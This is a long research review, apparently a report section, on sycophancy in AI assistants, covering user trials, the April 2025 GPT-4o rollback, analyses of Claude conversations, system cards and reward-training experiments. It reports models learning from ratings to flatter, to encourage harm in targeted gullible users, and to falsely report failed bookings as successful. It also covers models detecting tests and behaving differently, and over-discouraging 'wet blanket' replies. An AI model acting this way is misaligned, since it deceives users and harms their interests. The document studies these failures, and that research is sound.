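Immediate ratings would be less of a problem if people soon grew tired of an assistant that tries to please them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found signs that this happens with "relationship-seeking", in which an assistant jokes, claims feelings and experiences, and shows a personal interest in the user. The researchers used a steering vector, which alters the model's internal activity as it writes, instead of prompts. This let them adjust the behaviour in steps, from cold and formal to very friendly.

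In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked with one of five versions of an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the friendly, relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the friendly versions and partly because they came to find the cold ones more engaging. They didn't rate the friendly versions as more helpful overall. An extremely friendly assistant was less popular than a moderately friendly one.

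The friendly versions also slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but this effect faded over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The narrow interval is good evidence that, on average, friendly versions were neither much better nor much worse for emotional health than cold ones over four weeks.

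This trial offers some encouragement to developers who hope that users will correct the ratings themselves over time. However, people who talked with Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic assistant felt more understood as the weeks went by. Users may tire of a chatbot's jokes and invented memories sooner than of being told they are right.

People can also want an assistant more while liking it less. Over the month, about 23% of Kirk and colleagues' participants grew sadder when conversations ended, even as they enjoyed them less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. So a developer who replaced thumbs-up ratings with a count of return visits might reward attachment rather than benefit.

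In a small trial reported in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues built three AI exercise coaches on WhatsApp. One had instructions not to be empathetic, one had the model's ordinary empathy, and one looked for moments such as self-criticism and responded as a health professional might. Thirteen people used all three over six weeks. They struggled to tell the versions apart and often rated the coach without empathy as more engaging and useful. But with the more empathetic versions, their step counts increased more on average and their intention to follow advice rose faster.

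Ratings and results disagreed in this trial too, but in the opposite direction from what a defender of tough coaching would expect. The trial had thirteen participants, far too few to establish whether empathy gets people to walk more. It is more useful as a reminder that making a coach less warm doesn't make it more challenging, since all three coaches asked people to exercise and checked whether they had.

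### Following advice without feeling better

A challenge can help only if the user acts on it, and users do seem to act on what assistants tell them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems.

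Those figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because 59.5% of the people who had talked about hobbies also reported following its advice. Some may have counted things they would have done anyway. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, an experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), measured behaviour through real donations. Participants considered AI advisers more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than human ones. Yet they made similar donations whether they had talked to an AI, a person or nobody, so a highly rated adviser may change people's behaviour very little.

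In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, discussing a problem briefly lowered people's well-being compared with talking about hobbies, and there was no lasting difference between the groups. Someone who doubts that discomfort can help people would predict this result. But nobody had told the assistant to challenge people, and the trial can't show whether its advice lowered their mood or whether thinking about something like a bad job for 20 minutes was enough.

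Kirk and colleagues found something similar. They randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics, and after a month those who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations). Scores on general well-being scales seem to change little in response to anything an assistant says over a few weeks. If so, they are a poor measure of the benefit of a challenge, which might show up sooner in whether the worried user has talked to the partner.

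### How much support each claim has

The claim that flattery harms people has the most support. A sycophantic assistant left people a little less satisfied with their social lives than a neutral one did, and more inclined to treat AI as a substitute for friends and family when they wanted advice. It also left them less willing to make up after a conflict than a disapproving assistant did. These are differences in attitudes and intentions, and neither team showed that flattery made people more depressed or ended a friendship.

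There is little evidence that neutral advice improves people's lives. The neutral assistant in the three-week study may just have avoided the harm that flattery did, and GPT-4o's advice in Luettgau and colleagues' trial was no better for long-term well-being than a chat about hobbies. An assistant that does no harm is still worth having, but a developer couldn't justify it by pointing to improvements in users' lives.

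There is even less evidence that challenging people helps them. The best evidence is indirect, as disapproving replies were associated with more apologies, and an apology often helps. Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that friction with other people can be productive for healthy relationships, which is plausible, but these experiments didn't test it. In Naveed and Fain's study, the objective assistant led people to revise their emails more, but without visible improvement. Challenge may still help, since few researchers have compared it with neutral advice.

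People's immediate reaction to a challenge is much clearer. Experiments by three separate teams provide good evidence that people give an assistant lower ratings when it questions or disapproves of them. There is still little evidence that being challenged benefits them later.

### Paid participants, prompted assistants and unskilled challenge

The longest of these experiments, the small trial of exercise coaches, lasted six weeks, and the larger ones lasted a month or less. Flattery that slightly lowers satisfaction with friends after three weeks could do serious damage over two years, or people could get used to it. The benefits of being challenged might also take longer to appear.

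Ibrahim and colleagues also offered participants a $10 bonus for completing all 12 sessions, and 84.3% of people with an assistant did so, with no significant difference between the versions. This keeps the groups comparable, but it doesn't show developers whether the challenging assistant would drive away unpaid users, who could leave after the first evening.

Most participants also did not choose the assistant they got. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then assigned them a partner at random. Only those who had wanted the AI rated its support as better than a human's. People who ask for a challenging assistant might likewise rate it more highly than people who are given one, so it is worth testing coaching modes that users choose themselves. These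 preferences can change, though, as talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had originally wanted a person.

Most of the researchers used a prompt to produce flattery or challenge, whereas commercial assistants acquire these habits in training. A prompt can be a crude tool. Cheng's team made a model more critical just by having it begin its reply with "wait a minute". Preference training may produce subtler flattery than an instruction to agree does, such as leaving out an awkward question. However, Cheng and colleagues checked that their affirming assistant took the user's side about as often as leading commercial ones, and Naveed and Fain's ordinary model had no special prompt.

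The most serious limitation is that nobody made sure the challenges were good. Some evidence suggests that quality matters. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI when it was poorly justified. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on wording, flattering replies had a smaller advantage in moral trust over disapproving ones when both were warm and human-like. Warmth made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologize. A disapproving assistant could perhaps be warmer without becoming less effective, though the result on trust was only just significant.

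Ibrahim and colleagues instructed their challenging assistant to find flaws and contradictions in all 12 conversations. It had no memory, so it couldn't have told the worried user that this was the fifth such question this month, and it hadn't agreed on a goal with anyone. A good counsellor would have let some of those conversations pass without a challenge, because the person was exhausted or had reasoned well. The experiment measured the effect of an assistant that looks for something to criticize every time, so it is a poor guide to what a few well-timed challenges would do.

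## Records of deployed assistants: what users rewarded and how developers responded

Unlike the paid participants in those experiments, the users in companies' records brought their own problems and gave ratings only if they chose to. Some of these records cover more than a million conversations. In one case, a developer added users' ratings to its training and had to withdraw the resulting model within days.

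### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, hoping to give it a more intuitive personality. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

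In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Three days later, it described the training in more detail. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the assistant's memory and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

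OpenAI didn't publish the weights it used, but invented numbers can illustrate how a modest change could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the ratings count 0.4 times as much as the main signal, the frank reply scores 0.1 higher overall. If the main signal stays the same but the ratings count 0.8 times as much, the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher. At a β of 10, a model that started out writing both kinds equally often would end up writing frank replies 73% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second.

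The ratings probably contributed to the flattery, since people in controlled experiments also prefer flattering replies. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't report training a version that differed only in its use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Without that comparison, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings rather than the other changes.

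OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly gone well. In an A/B test, the company gave the update to a small group of users, who liked it, judging by their ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used the product. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions.

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward signal. If users enjoy flattery, a model that learns to flatter them will do well in both training and the test.

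Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a release even when a model's metrics look good, and to take its testers' impressions more seriously. It also acknowledged that it hadn't focused enough on people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In its first explanation, the company had said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback. That would be a kind of hindsight rating, and could matter a lot to the user who worries about a partner's messages. OpenAI didn't explain how it would collect such ratings, and didn't mention the plan in its second explanation.

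### When users missed the old model

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some mourned the old one as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. It then made GPT-5 warmer and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

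Users who missed GPT-4o may have missed its warmth, chattiness or familiarity rather than its flattery. OpenAI had already withdrawn the most flattering version in April, so they were missing a less flattering one. A developer can't tell from a drop in satisfaction which of these qualities users miss, and might make the model agree more when a kinder tone would have been enough.

Some users also have few alternatives. For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues interviewed 18 US adults who already used general-purpose assistants for emotional support, and eight of them kept a diary for four weeks. Several had given up therapy because of the cost, and others didn't want to burden their friends. Participants valued the support but described dependence and one-sided validation. Some kept using the assistants despite those worries.

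The researchers warn that model updates can unsettle relationships that users have built over months. A sudden change of tone may feel like a rupture in therapy, except that the user did nothing to cause it and can't talk it through with the version they knew. The study is too small to show how common this is, but the risk is a reason to introduce a more challenging assistant gradually.

OpenAI also began to rely more on clinicians' judgement. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that October, and added tests for emotional reliance. It reported that, in conversations with people in distress, 65 to 80% fewer replies fell short of the behaviour it wanted. Those figures don't measure whether the people who received the replies were better off.

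There is still demand for a more pleasant assistant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as promising to prioritize making future models "nice to work with". But Mowshowitz complains that the newest model is bad at working out what users want, a problem a developer could fix without adding flattery.

### How users rated troubling conversations

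Users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, also seem to favor questionable replies in their ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had a language model check 1.5 million Claude conversations for ones that might give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or lead the user to leave personal decisions to Claude. They call this risk "disempowerment potential", because the user might later regret what they came to believe or do.

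Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were much higher when people discussed relationships. In one group of conversations, users asked questions such as "does he love me", and Claude called their partners toxic or manipulative and told them to leave. In another, Claude wrote users' romantic messages in full and told them how many hours to wait before sending them.

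The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

| What the classifier detected | Share of thumbs up, compared with all rated conversations |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe risk of false beliefs | Higher |
| Moderate or severe risk of Claude's moral judgement replacing the user's | Higher |
| Moderate or severe risk of leaving personal decisions to Claude | Higher |
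| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs that the user had made a judgement at odds with their own values | Much lower |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Much lower |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings in the last two rows to regret. Some users sent a message that Claude had written for them, saw it go badly and returned to the same conversation, where they wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

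These users rated each conversation only once, so the study can't show whether any of them changed their minds. The low ratings are still the closest thing in these records to hindsight ratings, because the users had probably seen the consequences before rating.

People who had adopted false beliefs gave high ratings, and they might still do so if a developer asked them a month later. Most people whose conspiracy theories Claude had confirmed went on believing them, although some had lost money or damaged relationships by acting on them. Hindsight ratings can identify a message that backfired only if the user recognizes that it did.

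The comparison has other weaknesses. A rating covers the whole conversation, so a user who clicked thumbs up may have liked some other part of it. The researchers don't know how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Users who feel misled may not leave a rating.

A challenging assistant could cause the same kind of harm. If Claude told the worried user that the relationship was fine and that the real problem was their anxiety, that would challenge them, but it would also judge a relationship Claude had heard about from only one side. The researchers consider it safer to help people work out what they value than to give verdicts. Claude could challenge the user in that way by asking what they would need in order to stop checking.

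Anthropic doesn't train Claude on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, and Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that the company had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a person's judgement and generated 32 replies to each. They then used best-of-N selection, which picks the reply that the reward model scores highest from a set of N. The share of disempowering replies changed little as N increased.

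So the other criteria may have cancelled out most of the preference in users' ratings without producing a clear preference for the safer replies. But the prompts were deliberately unrealistic, and the model that graded the replies sometimes classified similar replies differently.

Sharma and colleagues also found that troubling conversations made up a growing share of rated conversations, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the researchers couldn't attribute the rise to them. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. They may also have had less reason to rate routine tasks as Claude made fewer ordinary mistakes, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings. Even with hundreds of thousands of conversations, company records can show a trend like this without showing whether training caused it.

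### How often Claude goes along with people

Severe cases are only a small part of the problem, since most unhelpful comfort looks harmless. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured ordinary sycophancy in conversations from March and April 2026. The researchers started with about 639,000 conversations, each with a different user, and selected roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. They then used a classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

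Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude sometimes agreed with users that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. It also helped people find signs of romantic interest in ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

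Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those in which they didn't. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Anthropic thinks that pushback, together with hearing only one side of the story, makes it hard for Claude to stay neutral.

More frequent pushback explains little of the gap by itself. If Claude had given in at the same average rates across all topics, the extra pushback would have raised sycophancy in relationship conversations from about 10% to 11%, well below the observed 25%. Claude may find pushback harder to resist when the subject is a partner, or it may be agreeing with many of these users before they argue.

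The 9% figure doesn't show how well Claude challenged people in the other 91% of conversations. Many of those conversations may not have needed a challenge, and the classifier didn't measure whether Claude missed good opportunities for one. Because the sample has only one conversation per user, it also can't show repetition across conversations, such as Claude reassuring the same person for the tenth time that "they're probably just busy".

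### Written principles in place of ratings

Anthropic used these findings to change Claude's training without asking users for different ratings. Its researchers created artificial conversations about relationships, based on the ways people push back, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave.

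In the January 2026 version of its guidelines for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be tactful but never dishonest, and rules out even white lies. Claude should not flatter people or try to keep them talking, and should care about their long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate request. It may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. To apply that last test, a judge has to predict how the user would rate the interaction in hindsight, which is difficult from the conversation alone.

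In its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its assistants to be honest and to help users rather than flatter them or always agree with them. The facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. An assistant can politely object when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but should respect the user's final decision.

Both companies also value people's right to decide for themselves, so a judge following either document could mark down an assistant that nags. The principles leave a lot of room for judgement. One judge might think that respecting the worried user's choices means answering the question for the tenth time, while another might think that honesty requires mentioning that the user keeps asking it.

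Principles affect a model only to the extent that training rewards it for following them. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update even though it already discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec and rewarded models for following the Spec. It concluded that stated goals must be backed by strong tests.

Anthropic tested its own change on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. It chose ones in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. Claude tends to stay consistent with its earlier replies, so this makes it harder for the model to change course. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in areas that the new training conversations didn't cover.

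In one of these conversations, a person asked whether their texts sounded anxious and clingy. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the person pushed back. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. Opus 4.7's response is close to what a good reply to the worried user might look like, because it reassures the person about the texts and still mentions their anxiety.

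Anthropic cautions that much else changed between the two models and that it has no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the new conversations. The evaluation also has a problem similar to the one with OpenAI's A/B test. One copy of Claude graded the training replies, and another Claude model judged whether sycophancy had fallen. If both miss the same kind of flattery, the improvement will look larger than it is. Staff checked a small number of the classifier's decisions by hand, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

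The researchers don't know what anyone did with the advice. They suggest interviewing people afterwards, which would at least show whether the person with the anxious texts felt better a month later.

### Sycophancy in recent system cards

Anthropic published a system card, a report on safety and behaviour, for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic, the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave needlessly discouraging "wet blanket" replies slightly more often.

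Anyone who trains an assistant to challenge people needs to measure excessive challenge as well as sycophancy. A developer who measured only sycophancy would mistake an assistant that challenges people too much for an improved one. For example, the assistant could give a user who is nervous about applying for a good job a list of reasons not to apply, and the reply would count as frank.

Later cards cover related problems more extensively. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on safety tests, including those for user wellbeing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from the same month, has sections on mental health conversations with simulated users and on deceiving users, but none with sycophancy in its title. In October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included a test called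 MentalHealthBench. These tests matter most for people in serious distress. A model could pass all of them and still give poor advice for months to someone who asks about a partner's texts every few days.

Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic's tools linked the model's sense of being tested to a choice it made in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

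A model might answer more frankly when a conversation looks like a test, and the test would then understate its sycophancy. Anthropic's method of continuing real conversations should make a test harder to recognize, since the messages come from people who wanted advice.

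## Training experiments: what models learn from ratings, clinical scales and simulated outcomes

Company records rarely show what a model learned from a particular reward, but researchers can find out by training copies of the same model on different rewards. Most of these experiments use small models and simulated people, so they show what a model can learn from a reward but not how much commercial assistants have learned from theirs.

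### Training on simulated thumbs up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment of this kind. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk with users simulated by language models, which gave feedback on its replies. They trained it towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the cycle with the updated model. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, can use separate thumbs up and thumbs down without needing two replies to the same message, so it suits the feedback companies get from users.

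In the therapy setting, users described a strong urge to do something harmful and rewarded the assistant for supporting it. The model gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use, violence and theft. When one user, a chef who had survived an overdose, wondered about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, the trained model called it a great idea.

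A model will probably learn to encourage harm if every user rewards it for doing so. The researchers also ran an experiment in which only some users rewarded harmful replies and the assistant had a "memory" describing each user's character. More surprisingly, even when 2% of users rewarded harm, the model learned to give harmful replies to those users and behaved well with everyone else.

For example, a user called Mateo wrote that he had yelled at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. When the memory described him as independent, the model praised him for recognizing the harm and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When the memory described him as gullible, the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that he needed to assert his dominance.

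The covariance theorem helps explain why so few users are enough. It applies to each prompt separately, and the prompt includes the memory, so ratings from the other 98% of users don't offset those from the 2%. Williams and colleagues expect that many real users in therapy-like conversations would rate a difficult truth above approval of something they know is harmful. An assistant with a memory might likewise learn to be frank with those users while still reassuring the user who worries about a partner's messages, if that user had always rewarded reassurance.

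One of the two main fixes the researchers tried was mixing ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up 75% of the data, the model still learned much of the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The mixture improved its scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem anyway, since the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original.

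They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the model being trained could still learn harmful habits from the borderline ones that got through.

The filter had an odder effect when the assistant made bookings. Without it, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Adding the filter stopped the lying, but the model began to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it agreed with someone interested in a film festival that subtitles could be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film first. This reply hid a technical fault, though it sounds like a considerate challenge to the user's plan.

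These results depend on simulated users whose preferences the researchers chose, and nobody knows how many real users would reward such replies. The experiment also used a small model from 2024. Later evidence supports the general worry more than the extreme behaviour. Users' ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, but that was milder than encouraging heroin use. Another team, whose work on hindsight appears below, used different training methods and found that ratings can rise while users end up worse off.

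### Punishing confrontation

If users' ratings teach a model to give in to users, one remedy is to have experts define good replies and to penalize bad ones. Chen and colleagues tried this with motivational interviewing and found that the models' main fault was confronting clients too much.

The researchers took 452 moments from real counselling transcripts in which a client argued against changing, and kept 142 of them, on separate topics, for testing. An AI judge scored replies from 0 to 3 on two scales.

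| Score | Goal persistence | Relational attunement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Abandons the change the client came to discuss | Argues, warns or gives orders |
| 1 | Drifts, with no link to that change | Offers only generic empathy |
| 2 | Keeps the subject alive | Reflects the client's position accurately |
| 3 | Also opens a concrete next step | Also reflects deeper feelings or the client's freedom to choose |

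A reply that scores at least 2 on both attunement and persistence counts as what counsellors call "rolling with resistance". A reply that scores at least 2 only on attunement counts as giving in, and one that does so only on persistence counts as confrontation.

Chen and colleagues tested three small models whose developers had already trained them as assistants. Before any further training, the models confronted clients in 24% to 60% of replies and gave in to them in only 3% to 8.5%. The replies were sampled with a lot of randomness, which brings out more failures. Qwen3, one of the three, rolled with resistance in 85% of replies when it always chose its most likely words.

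This result doesn't fit the common view that preference training makes assistants too agreeable, but it comes from a specific setting. The models had instructions to act as counsellors and knew what the client had come to discuss, often a risky habit such as drinking. The scale also counts unrequested advice as confrontation. An assistant that is pushy about alcohol could easily still tell the worried user that the partner is just busy.

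The researchers next trained the models with DPO on several sets of paired replies. The preferred replies in every set came from the same pool and scored well on both scales. The sets differed only in their rejected replies, which gave in, confronted the client or were a mixture of the two. A separate AI judge then compared each trained model's replies with the original model's, without labels showing which was which. It chose the reply that better kept the goal alive and, separately, the one that better respected the client's autonomy. A 50% win rate for the trained model means no change.

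| Model | Confronted clients before training | Gave in before training | Persistence win rate after punishing confrontation | Attunement win rate after punishing confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 8.5% | 40% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 3% | 39% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 7% | 38% | 55% |

Training that punished confrontation made all three models less persistent in all nine training runs. Only two of the models became more attuned, while the one that had confronted clients most often showed no measurable gain.

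In one test conversation, a client says he drinks five or six beers over an evening, but not quickly. The original Qwen3 points out that this can still be binge drinking and asks how he feels about that. Training against one fault had taught the model the opposite fault, agreeing too readily, so the trained version tells him that's a good point because how he drinks matters more than the total.

The likely cause is that both the preferred replies and the confrontational ones they were compared with kept pursuing the goal, so a model could not learn persistence from the comparison. A model can stop confronting people by phrasing its concern better or by dropping the subject, and the data did not penalize dropping the subject. The share of Qwen3's replies with pushy phrases such as "you should" fell from 31% to 22%.

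Stronger optimization made the problem worse. When Chen and colleagues cut the weight of the drift penalty from 0.5 to 0.05, which is within the range developers typically use, Qwen3's persistence win rate fell to 26% while its attunement rose to 73%.

They also tried several alternatives with Qwen3.

| What the researchers did | Persistence win rate | Attunement win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added one sentence to the prompt, no training | 45% | 81% |
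| Trained it to imitate good replies | 35% | 52% |
| Punished giving in | 52% | 53% |
| Punished both faults equally | 42% | 58% |
| Punished confrontation | 40% | 61% |

The sentence in the prompt instructed the model to reflect the client's position without arguing and to keep the session's direction open. It raised attunement more than any of the training did, with no significant loss of persistence. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can be attuned without giving up the goal, and that the loss of persistence in the trained models comes from the optimization.

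That seems plausible, but the evidence is a little weaker than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the prompt's persistence score runs from 37% to 53%, so the prompt may have reduced persistence as much as the training did. Training the model to imitate good replies also reduced persistence without penalizing anything, so the examples themselves may have been partly responsible. The prompt did have one clear advantage, since it mentioned both goals and the preference pairs did not.

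Penalising the models for giving in to worried users had little effect, mainly because they rarely did so. The researchers could collect only 20 training pairs in which Qwen2.5 gave in and 47 in which Llama did. Training on scripted failures didn't change behaviour either, because it only discouraged replies that the model would hardly ever have written. The same training might work better on an assistant that often gives in, which would produce more failures of its own to learn from.

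Chen and colleagues recommend penalizing both faults. But when they trained on an equal mixture of the two sets of rejected replies, the result fell between the two extremes, so combining the sets isn't enough by itself.

The effects are also small. On the 0-to-3 scales, Qwen3's average persistence stayed at 2.92 after the training against confrontation, and its attunement rose from 2.25 to 2.39. The loss of persistence showed up only when the judge compared two replies side by side. The judge also assessed single replies rather than whole conversations, whereas a good counsellor may concede a point and return to it ten minutes later. No real client received any of the replies, so the experiment can't show which version would have helped someone drink less.

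### Clinical scales as rewards

Other researchers have used clinical standards to reward whole conversations. *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use to grade CBT therapists on 11 skills. The model held ten-message conversations with simulated patients. Its reward for each conversation was an AI judge's skill score, scaled from 0 to 1, minus penalties for four safety failures, such as not responding to a crisis.

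After training, the average skill score from human experts rose from 0.10 to 0.60, and the AI judge's score rose from 0.16 to 0.59. The two increases are similar, which suggests that the model wasn't just exploiting the judge's mistakes. The experts also found fewer safety failures.

However, the reward covers only nine of the 11 skills, because Huang and colleagues left out those on which their two licensed practitioners agreed too little. One of these was guided discovery, in which a therapist asks questions that help patients examine their own beliefs. It is probably the skill on the scale closest to a helpful challenge, yet the practitioners' agreement on it was only 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Leaving out an unreliable score is sensible, but the model then gets no direct credit for asking the worried user what the checking achieves.

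*PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the motivational interviewing study) uses simulated clients that follow scripts. Over 40 to 50 turns, the client gives the counsellor chances to use particular skills. At one point the client stops steering the conversation, to test whether the counsellor moves it to the next stage. An AI judge compares conversations in pairs, and the researchers train a reward model on the results. A model trained with this reward model beat its original version 62 to 25.

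This method can reward some initiative that wouldn't show in a single friendly reply. But the judging criteria came partly from about 200 people who gave real-time feedback during a month of counselling sessions with language models. Their immediate reactions may still have influenced the criteria, despite screening by experts.

A simulated client who gives in too easily can also distort the reward. *When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that such clients often become cooperative after a few turns, so a merely pleasant counsellor seems to be making progress. The paper's own simulated clients have written-out beliefs and resist when the counsellor appears to confirm their fears. For example, a client who expects criticism becomes defensive if the counsellor sounds critical.

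With these clients, an AI judge still gave the highest marks to large general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4. Qin and colleagues think those marks were too high, because the models mostly gave information and asked safe questions instead of dealing with the clients' resistance. The researchers also trained a counselling system that picks a strategy and then writes a reply. Four CBT practitioners rated one version of it highest among six systems. None of the six was a general-purpose model working alone, so the practitioners' ratings can't show whether the AI judge overrated such models.

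Part of their reward depends on how much the client's emotions improve during the conversation, so a client who ends a session upset but benefits later would lower the score. The rest rewards progress through the planned stages, which may partly offset this.

One study of resistance found that models confront clients too much and the other found that they avoid difficult moments, but the studies tested different models and define good counselling differently. Qin and colleagues include confrontation among the strategies a counsellor may choose, while motivational interviewing treats it as a mistake. A firm reply could therefore earn a reward under one clinical standard and a penalty under another. A developer who adopts a clinical scale also adopts one school's view of when to challenge people.

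### What clinicians can check

Researchers also need to check the reward models themselves. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 118 CBT cases, some real and some simulated, each with six sessions. Each reward model is given a summary of the case so far and should prefer the original counsellor's reply to one that a language model wrote with a subtle fault. The faults are based on 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported, such as feeling judged.

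The best reward model picked the original reply 86% of the time against one faulty reply, but only 67% against four. The test with four faulty replies is closer to actual training, in which a model writes many replies and learns from the highest-scoring ones. Reward models were worse at detecting faults such as making a client lose hope than at detecting obvious ones such as not listening.

One of the 21 faults is "unpleasant feelings during therapy". A developer who chose a reward model by its score on this test might get one that penalizes useful discomfort. The risk is limited because the original replies come from CBT, which regularly asks patients to question their thoughts, so some of the preferred replies are probably uncomfortable too.

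Three licensed practitioners checked 200 of the pairs and chose the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. Clinicians evidently agree well when one reply contains a deliberate fault, but much less about challenge, as the low agreement on guided discovery shows. In Chen and colleagues' study, three coders with counselling training barely agreed on goal persistence (0.13 on a similar agreement scale), partly because one of them gave high marks to pushy replies.

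Clearer instructions can make ratings more consistent. Chen and colleagues' AI judges at first disagreed about whether a reply continued to address the user's goal. When the researchers required them to quote the words that did so, agreement rose from 0.33 to 0.60. Human raters could follow the same rule. For example, a rater could credit a reply with bringing up the worried user's repeated checking only by pointing to the sentence that does so.

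It would also help to have clinicians review a dataset as a whole. In the motivational interviewing experiment, a clinician who read the pairs one at a time would probably have approved nearly all of them, because a tactful reply is better than a confrontational one. But the set contained no examples of a pleasant reply losing because it dropped the subject. Someone who asked which kinds of bad reply the pairs failed to penalize might have noticed this before training began.

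### Rewards from simulated hindsight

Clinicians and users usually judge a reply before its consequences are known. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let the judge see simulated consequences first.

They start from the difference between two ways of valuing a conversation:

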